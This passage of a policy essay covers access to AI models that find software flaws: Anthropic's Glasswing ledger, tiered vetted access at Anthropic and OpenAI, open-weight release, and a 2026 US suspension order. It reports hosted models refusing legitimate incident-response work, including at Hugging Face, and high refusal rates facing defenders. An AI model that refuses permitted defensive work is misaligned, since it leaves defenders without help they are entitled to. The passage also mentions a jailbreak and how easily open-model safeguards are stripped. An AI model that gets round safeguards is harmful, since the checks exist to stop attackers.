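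This guards against Anthropic inventing or improving findings afterwards. It can't show that a flaw was serious, and the ledger covers 7,349 entries, not all 37,966 suspected flaws. It also helps only once Anthropic reveals the descriptions, which it had done for 27 of 1,611 entries by June, according to the Atlantic Council.

Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher whose exploitation counts appeared under the first test, has examined the ledger most closely. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws in September, while the dashboard showed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades, while maintainers put only 51.3% there. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

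In November he was harsher. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in the ledger, only 15 more than two months before, and calls the record damning. Over the same two months the dashboard's total rose by 208. The ledger reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure period ends, so the dashboard might include a repair first. If that explains the difference, repairs were slow but hadn't stalled.

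Garrity also treats a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. But Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of its own findings, so the jump reflects its record-keeping more than discoveries by others.

He reports that attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 published flaws he credits to Anthropic, and he takes this as evidence that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. But we would also expect a low number if maintainers had repaired the flaws before attackers found them, and we can't tell from the count which explanation is right.

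Schneier's complaint is now somewhat weaker for the open-source scan, because outsiders can compare hundreds of entries with public repairs. Anyone can also read Firefox's code. The complaint still applies to the partners' 10,000 flaws, which the ledger doesn't cover. In May, Anthropic said that partners could share their findings with the public and the press, and that the partners had asked for the earlier confidentiality, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Companies rarely volunteer their own unrepaired flaws, so permission to publish may not change much.

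### Organisations that gain least

Glasswing's partners are among the best-equipped defenders in the world, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about "trailing-edge organizations", firms that run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The survey also found that 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

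This neglect can be a reasonable decision for the firm. Skilled attackers were scarce and went after targets that paid well, so a small firm could expect them to leave it alone. When a breach happened, much of the cost fell on customers whose data leaked, and the firm rarely had to compensate them. Many firms spend more on security only after an attack.

AI changes the first part of that calculation. Suppose an attack on a clinic has a one in ten chance of getting criminals $20,000, so an attempt is worth $2,000 on average. If a skilled person needs a week to do it, at a cost of $5,000, the attack isn't worth attempting. If an AI agent does the same work for $200, the clinic becomes a target, even though its defences are as good as before. These figures are invented, but Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, who wrote the paper, worry about this mechanism.

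Access to the same AI helps the clinic much less. A tool that finds flaws in source code is of little use to it because suppliers own the software in its scanner and patient-record system. Even with a perfect description of a flaw, the clinic's technician, if there is one, couldn't repair it. The technician has to notice that the supplier has released an update, work out which machines need it and find time to install it.

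Hospitals and utilities can struggle to find a good time to install an update. A hospital can't easily restart its record system mid-shift, and a water company can't stop its pumps to see whether an update works. A faulty update could interrupt service just as an attack would, so waiting is sometimes the careful choice. Some control equipment is so old that its manufacturer no longer issues updates.

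Money alone doesn't solve this either. In TechTarget, a Red Hat vice president estimated that the 500 largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. Red Hat sells help with patching, which may bias the estimate, but it is not far from the nine weeks that *The Oracle's Gambit* assumed for full installation. Microsoft has plenty of money, yet American investigators partly blamed an inadequate security culture for the break-in it suffered in 2023.

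Wide access can still protect a small organisation through its suppliers. Murphy and Stone accept that a company using Apple's devices or Google's servers benefits from those firms' spending on security, but say the benefit doesn't extend to the company's own software and equipment. Anthropic seems to have had suppliers in mind in June, when it said that many of the new partners maintained software that lots of other organisations depend on. Giving a strong model to one supplier of hospital software could do more to protect clinics than giving it to every clinic.

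The rest may benefit most from measures that have little to do with finding flaws. Anthropic's update advises organisations to require two-factor authentication, tighten their default network settings and keep thorough logs, because these measures work even when a patch arrives late. Organisations can take these steps without a frontier model, but they need somebody with the time to do the work.

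### Countries with few defenders

The same shortages can affect a whole country. Anthropic's dashboard includes a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, the software that many health ministries in Africa and Asia use to collect data from clinics. Flaws of this type let an intruder insert commands into a database. The software's developers, who work mainly from the University of Oslo, have to repair such a flaw only once. But a ministry that runs its own copy has to install the new version, and if it has adapted the system to its own forms, it has to test those too. If two people look after the national system and one leaves, installation may be delayed for months.

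People with these skills are often hard to keep. Murphy and Stone observe that well-paid software jobs draw capable people away from crime, and that crime is more attractive where there is no large technology industry to hire them. In such a country, willing attackers may start using a powerful, widely available tool sooner than paid defenders do. The threat of arrest also deters less where the police can't investigate a break-in or get help from abroad. Neither effect has been measured, and a country with few connected systems also has fewer targets.

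Defender-first programmes may unintentionally exclude such countries. If most partners are organisations whose failure could affect more than 100 million people, the national health system of a country of 15 million isn't an obvious candidate, however much its people depend on it. Anthropic said it hoped to extend the project to many more countries. Until it does, that health system relies on foreign suppliers that have access, or on an open model its staff can run.

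Hosted access can also end for reasons unrelated to the user. A ministry abroad that relied on Anthropic's strongest models would have lost them immediately after the American government's June order. A ministry using open weights would avoid that problem, but its staff would still have to install the patches.

### Whether better models will remove the bottleneck

People who favour wide access can reasonably reply that AI is improving quickly at computer work, which includes checking reports and writing patches. If models take over these tasks too, the shortage of skilled staff may matter much less, and a volunteer or a clinic could get the kind of help that only Mozilla has now.

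Some evidence from 2026 supports them. Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches by June. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that examines open-source projects and sends the findings to maintainers without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other reports or known issues, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption software protects much of the internet, called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but said Anthropic's were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He especially valued reports that came with a working attack, because an engineer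 can verify those at once.

The results for curl, a program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data, were less encouraging. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent its maintainers 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by the project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reports that they confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no effect on security, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

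The two results conflict less than they seem to. The scanner had rated all 97 findings high or critical, whereas it had rated 44 of curl's 45 low and one medium. Maintainers had also confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl during 2026, so presumably few serious ones were left to find. They had recently raised their threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, too. For curl, the model was good at finding real problems (41 of the 45 reports pointed to one) but poor at judging whether they mattered. That judgement depends on how people use the program, which isn't fully clear from the code.

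Stenberg also found that a few of the proposed patches were almost right, but that most repairs still needed a person to read an overlong report and write the fix. By the time he wrote, his team had dealt with 30 of the 41 problems. That is fast, but curl has a full-time lead developer and an active team. He was considering leaving the programme if the findings remained so trivial. Anthropic intends the scanner for teams that can already keep up with serious reports, so in its present form it goes to the projects that are least short of people to handle them.

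Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs an attacker could control and how to rate severity, and future models may learn to work this out for themselves. Sorting reports is therefore the part of the bottleneck that AI seems most likely to remove. Reports went from "appalling" to good in about a year and a half, and it isn't unreasonable to forecast that patches will improve as quickly. As of October, though, the experts Todd consulted for *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still thought repair was the real bottleneck.

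Approval will probably be harder to automate. Claude Security proposes patches, but Anthropic's *Claude Security* says that nothing ships without the customer's consent. There is good reason to keep a person in that role, because a system that accepts every update within minutes would accept malicious ones just as quickly. The Atlantic Council describes two attacks, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, in which malicious packages copied themselves through the services that distribute open-source software. Faster patching gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw after its fix comes out, but it also leaves less time to notice a problem with the fix.

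Installing a patch depends mostly on where the software runs. If a clinic's records sit on its supplier's servers, the supplier can patch them for every customer overnight, and better models could soon make that routine. If the software is inside an X-ray machine or a pump controller, someone still has to decide when the machine can stop, and be there in case it doesn't restart.

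## Choosing between hosted, vetted and open access

A clinic that needs its record system patched does not need a frontier model. The system's supplier may need a model that finds flaws, and a firm hired to test the supplier's defences may need one that also builds working attacks. A developer can meet these different needs by offering the same model in several forms at once, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. Anyone who proposes to widen access therefore has to specify who would get which form, and for how long.

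A developer can choose between general hosted access with safeguards, vetted access, a defender-first release and open weights. It can publish the weights either after training the model to refuse harmful requests or with hardly any safeguards. Only publishing the weights is irreversible, so a developer can move from vetted to open access but not back. That is a good reason to start with the narrower form when the four tests give an unclear answer, but not a decisive one, because the delay harms defenders who have no other source of a comparable model.

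### Matching the form to the capability and the user

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for a developer deliberately shaping who can use a powerful tool so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. They complain that AI companies usually ask how people could misuse a capability and seldom ask whether the most important defenders could adopt it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, describes Project Glasswing as a differential access programme.

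Promoting access, the mildest version, suits low-risk capabilities. The developer spreads them as widely as possible, by publishing the model or by giving defenders early access and money to adopt it. Managing access suits medium-risk capabilities. The developer checks who its users are and gives more trusted ones more freedom. Denying access by default suits capabilities that could, for instance, give a small criminal group the powers of a state. Only a few defenders get these, after rigorous checks and under constant monitoring.

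Even under the strictest approach, the developer is supposed to find a way for other defenders to benefit. For example, a government could keep the model to itself, use it to run test attacks on a water company's systems, and give the company a list of its weak points.

The choice depends partly on how capable the model is. Britain's AI Security Institute grades cyber skills from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state), and a developer would use the model's highest grade in any area. A model graded 2 for reconnaissance and 5 for writing attacks would therefore count as a 5.

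The right level of access also depends on how well a defender can use the tool and protect it from theft, and on how many people rely on that defender. Makers of operating systems rank high on both, so they would get the strongest tools first. Many people rely on a water utility, but it may have nobody who could run the model or protect the account, so it might benefit more if its suppliers had access. Independent researchers are often skilled, though few people depend on any one of them. Together they can do a lot for open-source software, which is a reason to give many of them access to a tool with some limits.

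Grading models by capability overlooks that a very capable model adds little risk if people can already download one as good. Advocates of differential access would therefore promote wide access to a model that open ones already match. Their other criterion, the maturity of defenders, is harder to justify because it sends the best tools to those who already have the best staff. They concede that badly designed tiers could widen this gap between defenders. They also warn against restricting access too much, because defenders who have never used a capability will be unprepared if a hostile state steals or builds it.

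### Hosted access for everyone

With general hosted access, anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts, according to *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for security users. The safeguards are strict beyond these everyday tasks, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that they block most cyber work.

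Safeguards have to be strong enough that attackers can't get round them and precise enough that they don't stop legitimate users. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. About a week later it launched Fable 5, a public model of that class, and chose strength over precision. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might suffer.

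In a later test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated multi-stage attacks, five times each. With the public safeguards on, all 50 attempts ended at the first prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Safeguards ought to stop simulated attacks, so the result doesn't show how often they block honest technicians. But by August many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

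Hosted access can also end without warning. Anthropic received the government order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could switch to a weaker one, but a security team that relied on Fable 5 lost it for more than two weeks.

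### When safeguards shut out the defender

The refusals came at a particularly bad time for Hugging Face, while it was investigating its July break-in. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it noticed the intruder through monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Staff then used AI agents to go through the attack log, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

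The staff first tried commercial models, whose safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Fortune (2026) later reported that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company.

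Safeguards that filter requests only by their content can therefore block defenders during an emergency. Before an incident happens, the company advises, defenders should choose and check a capable model they can run in-house. It adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The episode is also weak evidence that open models help defenders on balance. Attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, and one successful investigation is not enough to tell how much they gain from it. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, because running AI models is its business. One commenter on the disclosure pointed out that the company has chips to spare when it is hacked, and asked whether a smaller model would be enough for everyone else.

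Vetted access was another possible remedy besides open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic already ran programmes that relaxed the safeguards for approved security staff, and a suitable approval might have let the analysis through. But Hugging Face would have needed that approval in advance, because it needed its answers within hours. Even in December, Anthropic aimed to decide the simplest applications in two days.

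### How Anthropic and OpenAI admitted security users

Anthropic began with a short list of organisations and had admitted about 200 to Project Glasswing by June. Those that joined in June had to meet its security requirements. Axios reported that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying for a place, which presumably favoured those with the staff to lobby. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, so its partners were at most about one in a thousand of them.

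OpenAI started with individuals, introducing automated identity checks in February for people who wanted fewer refusals on security work. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set a goal of expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued there that it shouldn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and wanted objective criteria instead of case-by-case choices. Its most permissive model at the time, GPT-5.4-Cyber, still went first to a limited group of vetted firms and researchers.

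By the autumn the two companies had similar systems. The programme that took in the Glasswing partners in October has three tiers. OpenAI had set up two tiers in August, as its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains. The table compares their conditions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tier for most defenders | Defense Access, for investigating incidents, analysing malicious software and confirming flaws | Daybreak Blue, for similar work and for checking patches |
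| Tier for testing by simulated attack | Red Team Access, for up to 75 users per organisation | Daybreak Red, with a specially trained model |
| Tier for the most critical systems | Specialized Access, for up to 25 users per organisation, reviewed together with the US government | None |
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Both tiers |
| Account security | Two-factor authentication for all; background checks and company-controlled devices for the higher tiers | Identity checks for all; physical security keys for individual accounts since September |
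| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps users' data, with some exemptions | OpenAI monitors use, and may limit permissive models where it can't keep data |

The two companies loosen their restrictions in different ways. OpenAI protects its public service by screening requests and by training the model to refuse some of them. Daybreak Blue removes the screening. On a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine, the public GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5% of the time, and with Blue access it complied 2.0% of the time, so nearly all the refusals on this test came from the model's training. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for Daybreak Red, and it complied with 95.0% of the requests. An earlier version made for the same purpose complied with 57.3%, and researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

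Anthropic relaxes its models' safeguards by tier. In its test of 50 simulated attacks, the safeguards under Defense Access blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. OpenAI's figures aren't comparable because they measure whether a model answers a request, while Anthropic's measure whether it completes an attack. In both systems, the lower tier still stops most offensive work, so it suits a hospital's security team better than a firm that tests hospitals' security.

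Vetting can confirm who somebody is and where they work, but not what they intend. Thieves may also take over an approved account, which is why Anthropic requires users who connect by program to replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it will stop accepting such keys even in the lowest tier and will require a login method that resists fake websites. A bank can manage that easily, but an unpaid maintainer may find it one more chore and go without the tool.

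Other applicants fail for reasons they can't change. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are sensible, but they could exclude a blameless health ministry because of the government it belongs to.

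Vetting also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but in December high demand was slowing reviews. An applicant for a higher tier can use a lower one it qualifies for while it waits, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. This works for planned tests, but less well for a team that discovers during an attack that it needs more access.

### Giving users the result without the model

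A developer can avoid some of these problems by giving users a model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer a model directly, and that someone who only receives a patch or an alert has much less opportunity to do so. Security firms can build the model into their own products on the same principle.

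OpenAI lets approved security firms use its models on their customers' behalf. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the conditions can include agreed limits on what a firm may test, a log of the work and human oversight, and the customer never gets access to the model. Anthropic similarly lets approved firms sell finished work that their own staff have reviewed, but not yet products that let customers prompt the model freely.

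A product that checks code and returns patches or warnings seems the best form of access for a clinic, which wouldn't know what to ask a model. It isn't entirely safe, because a suggested patch also reveals where the flaw is, so an attacker could learn something by submitting someone else's open-source code. It also rules out work that nobody has built a product for. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, had to adapt their analysis to an unfamiliar log, and an automatic list of patches would have helped them little.

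### A head start that has to end

Unlike vetted access, a defender-first release restricts access only temporarily. It makes the most sense where defenders can do lasting work in advance, such as clearing a backlog of old flaws from a browser. Defenders have no comparable backlog to clear against criminals who imitate voices, though banks could use six months' warning to change how they confirm payments.

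A developer may not control when its head start ends. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it in one skill about two months later. This doesn't refute the forecast, which was about many companies, but defenders who had planned their repairs around six months would have had less time than they expected. A developer that announces how long its head start will last should plan for the earliest date a rival could plausibly catch up.

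Anthropic never gave the public the partners' version of its model. It released Fable 5 instead, with most cyber work blocked, and the partners moved into Specialized Access in October. The head start thus became a permanent tier for the more dangerous abilities. There is a case for this, because a head start does little if it ends before the repairs are finished, and in October Anthropic (2026) conceded that finding flaws had not yet reduced the risk enough. But whoever runs a permanent tier has to keep justifying the exclusion, because the people left out can't expect to get access later, as they could with a temporary one.

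### Safeguards on a model anyone can download

Open weights avoid most of the failures of hosted access. Nobody can switch the model off, an investigator can keep sensitive data in-house, and researchers can study and adapt the model itself. The economic gains are probably large too, though *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of advanced open models and inferred their value from research on open science and open-source software.

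Users can still easily remove the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, add that well-meaning users can also weaken them by accident when they adapt a model, and that standard tests often miss the change. A hospital that trains a model on its own paperwork could make it less safe without knowing.

Licences don't reliably prevent misuse of open models. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model, because monitoring a model after release is so hard.

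Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release rather than a simple choice between open and closed. Under this approach, developers make a model more open only as they show that its risks are manageable. Özcan and colleagues also argue that one rule for all open models would make little sense, since some of the ten most downloaded text models were around 400 times larger than others. A tiny model that sorts email needs less scrutiny than a frontier model that writes attacks.

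The choice depends largely on what evidence would show that a risk is manageable. Özcan and colleagues warn that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety. That is reasonable because capabilities are still growing, but it means the evidence has to come from tests before release. The *International AI Safety Report* found that test scores alone predict real-world risk poorly. A developer could first run a model as a hosted service and learn from actual use, but that would show only what people do while the developer is watching.

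The most useful test for releasing a model's weights may be whether the developer would release them without safeguards, since determined users can remove those safeguards. If not, the safeguards are a poor reason to go ahead, at least until someone shows that they survive modification. Even a developer that would release the weights without safeguards should include them, because they may deter some casual misusers.

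Under this test, publishing with safeguards and publishing without them differ less than they seem to, because skilled defenders and attackers can adapt either version. The choice affects people who use the model unmodified, including small organisations doing honest security work and opportunists. Removing the safeguards keeps the model from refusing legitimate security requests, but also makes misuse easier for opportunists. That is acceptable for a weak model, or for one no better than what people can already download, but not for a model with a new capability that would let a single user cause a disaster.

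Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that tiered release also lacks a common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A careful developer is then at a disadvantage for waiting, while the capability spreads anyway. The companies behind the open letter of July 2026 could fairly add that the developer's customers are at a disadvantage too. This weakens the argument for restricting a capability that several rivals are about to publish, but not the argument for restricting one that nobody has published yet. The first release of a dangerous capability does the most to spread it, and the developer responsible can't justify that release by pointing to an earlier one.

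### Which form suits which capability

The appropriate form of access to a capability can change with circumstances. A developer might give defenders early access to a tool that finds software flaws, move to vetted access while safeguards improve, and release the weights openly once comparable models are free to download. The conditions below assume that the developer has already applied the four tests.

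| Form of access | Better choice when |
|---|---|
| General hosted access with safeguards | Most uses are harmless, safeguards can recognise most of the harmful ones, and users can cope if the service refuses them or stops |
| Results only, through a tool or a security firm | Users need a patch, a warning or a report, and have neither the staff nor the need to direct the model |
| Vetted access | The same request is legitimate from one person and dangerous from another, substitutes are scarce, and the developer can check applicants before they need help; for a capability that could cause a catastrophe in one use, the group should be very small |
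| Defender-first release | Defenders can finish a definite piece of protective work, have the authority and staff to do it, and can do so before a rival publishes something comparable |
| Open weights with safeguards | The developer would accept the risk even if users removed the safeguards, and many users need to keep their data in-house, adapt the model or protect themselves against losing it |
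| Unrestricted open weights | The capability is weak or people can already download one as good, and refusals would mostly obstruct legitimate work |

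## Who controls the tool, and what concentration does to resilience

Whichever form of access people get, someone else usually keeps some control over the tool. This leaves a gap in Altman and Pachocki's case for access, because shared power may well make societies more resilient even if shared use does not. One goal in their plan is to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", meaning an AI about as able as a person at most kinds of work, but OpenAI could still decide what it would do and for how long.

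### Older arguments about technology and power

The American critic Lewis Mumford argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since the first kingdoms of the Near East. "Democratic" technology is small in scale and directed by the farmer or craftsman who uses it. It achieves less, but it adapts and recovers well because it is widespread and needs little. "Authoritarian" technology organises thousands of people under central command, as in the labour armies of the Pharaohs. It is far more powerful and produced the first large food surpluses, but in the ancient world a single break in the chain of command could bring it down.

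Mumford surveys five thousand years in a few pages and never compares how particular societies came through particular shocks. His own example of the Roman Empire is mixed. Once Rome had broken resistance and collected its taxes, it left its provinces much local autonomy, which suggests that a central power can last longer by leaving some decisions to others.

Mumford's account of modern technology bears more directly on AI. He thought that machines had ended the system's old reliance on workers who might disobey, and that the system had won people's consent with what he called a "magnificent bribe". Everyone may claim a share of its food, transport, medical care and entertainment, provided they ask for nothing it doesn't offer. Access to a chatbot that its users can't inspect, alter or keep fits this description quite well. Mumford did not deny that the goods were real, and accepting them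 may be sensible. But receiving them doesn't give people power, so wide access is little evidence that power is shared.

Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) asks whether a technology can itself favour some people over others. One of its cases is a mechanical tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could justify buying one. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew. By the late 1970s roughly 32,000 jobs had been lost, though nobody had planned this outcome. A free AI model could have a similar effect if only organisations with a data centre can run it.

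Winner also considered a stronger claim, that some technologies require a particular kind of power. The atom bomb is his clearest example, because it needs a strict chain of command even in a democracy. Solar panels are compatible with local control, but their advocates don't claim that they require democracy. AI models seem closer to solar panels. A hosted model needs an operator in charge, but a town or a ministry could run an open one. Nothing would oblige the people running it to consult anyone, however. Winner was wary of inventors' promises of democracy, because people had also called the factory, the telephone, television and nuclear power democratising. He thought societies have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before investment and habit fix its form.

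The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied arrangements that fit neither of Mumford's categories. She called them polycentric because they have many overlapping centres of decision, each partly independent. *Beyond Markets and States*, her 2009 Nobel lecture, describes research on American police forces. She and her colleagues found no large centralised force that consistently outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods, although larger units did better at specialised work such as crime laboratories. She also found that local users of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems often managed them well when they made their own rules, watched one another and punished cheating, mildly at first.

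Ostrom's cases therefore support sharing power under rules rather than simply handing out tools. They also depend on people being able to see what the others do, and strangers who download the same model can't watch each other the way farmers on the same canal can. Her approach is easier to apply to the institutions around AI, where several bodies can each test a model and check the others. Similarly, Siddarth suggests in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* that standards bodies for outside audits be modelled on the polycentric forums that govern the internet.

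### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes one of the most developed recent cases for spreading power through technology in *My techno-optimism* (2023). His argument starts from a fear about governments. Distance and limited attention used to restrain even despotic rulers, who had to rely on local officials to carry out their orders. He notes that OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and worries that similar tools would let a political elite of 500 control an entire country. Robot armies would also remove the soldiers who can refuse an order. He credits such refusals with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the Berlin Wall to open.

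Buterin's answer is "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. He argues that inventors should speed up technologies that protect people without relying on a central authority. He also argues that free government does better where defence is easy, and contrasts Switzerland, protected by its mountains, with the open Eurasian steppes. A few examples can't establish this, and Afghanistan, which is also mountainous, is a counterexample. His reasoning about motives is more persuasive. If laboratories can make vaccines quickly, governments have less reason to pursue people who spread a disease, and if software is secure, they have less reason to spy on everyone to catch hackers.

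Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) describes what goes wrong when people drop part of its programme. If they spread technology without caring whether it favours defence, society faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as its protector and never giving up power. If they centralise control for the sake of safety, the centre may itself become dangerous. Buterin's examples from Covid-19 include the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the virus was airborne and the unproven possibility that government-funded research caused the pandemic.

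Buterin thinks many enthusiasts for decentralised AI pay too little attention to defence, so supporters of open models can't simply count him as an ally. He imagines, for example, a pocket air tester that detects a new virus. Society could give one to everybody, because nobody can attack anyone with it. A model that finds software flaws is a harder case, because giving everyone better tools can help attackers before defenders.

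Buterin found one objection from people who work on AI safety the most compelling. They argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, defensive technology won't be ready, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work. He proposed legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one without military ties, all signed a permission every week. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't single out a country or a company.

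Any one of those bodies could still stop the world's largest computers by refusing to sign. So even a committed opponent of central control accepts a central switch for emergencies, while trying to prevent anyone from using it selectively.

In a later essay, *Balance of power*, Buterin worries about big government, big business and the mob, and wants each to limit the others. He thinks economies of scale now help whoever is already ahead, partly because companies can sell the use of a product while keeping buyers from studying or changing it. He wants governments to push companies to share more control, for example through standards that let rival products work together.

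### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Seger and colleagues distinguish four things that people mean by "democratising AI":

| What becomes more widely shared | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | Cheaper services, or simpler ones that need no technical training |
| Development | More people help to design and build AI | BLOOM, a language model covering 46 languages that over 1,000 volunteers developed |
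| Profits | More people receive the money AI earns | A "windfall clause", under which a company whose profits reached, say, 1% of world output would have to give much of them away |
| Governance | More people influence decisions about how others build, share, use and regulate AI | A public decision to license a dangerous tool to a few users |

Siddarth, who also worked on the longer paper, lists "benefits" where that paper lists "profits", and counts shared computers and datasets as benefits. The change makes little difference here, because people can receive money or computing time from an institution they cannot influence.

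Of wider use, development, profits and governance, only governance gives people power over decisions about AI, including a decision to reduce its use and development. Seger and colleagues therefore judge the other three by the interests and values of the people affected, rather than treating them as good in themselves.

In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues argue that democratising AI requires democratic governance, especially for decisions that affect society as a whole. They regard two exercises in public consultation, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, as promising first steps. But a company can usually ignore what the public tells it, so consultation gives people less power than a vote or a law would.

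### Who decided, in June 2026

The American government's order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 showed how little control users have over the tools they use. Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Anthropic routed risky requests to a weaker model and told users so, except when it suspected them of trying to copy Fable 5's abilities through distillation. AI researchers objected to this secrecy, and Anthropic made the switch visible on 11 June, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Users had no formal say, but their protest led the company to change its policy within two days.

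They had no such influence over the government. Stimson writes that on 12 June Amazon alerted senior White House officials to a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The government's order that day applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans lost access too because, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

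Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood the technique to be asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said this had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find. Anthropic had a strong interest in describing the problem as small. But if the order was as vague as the company says, customers could not judge whether it was justified.

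The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Foreign customers could reasonably ask how this would affect them.

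On 11 June, a hypothetical Kenyan software company that had built its product on Fable 5 could use the model for most things, including developing that product. It had no share in Anthropic's profits and no say over how Anthropic or the US government governed the model. A day later it had lost the model and whatever part of its product depended on it. The company had lacked a say all along, but it had little reason to notice before the order.

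The order was not obviously undemocratic, since an elected government issued it. But foreigners couldn't vote for that government, and even Americans had no published reasons by which to judge the order. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Such a law could give the Kenyan company warning and a reason, though not a vote.

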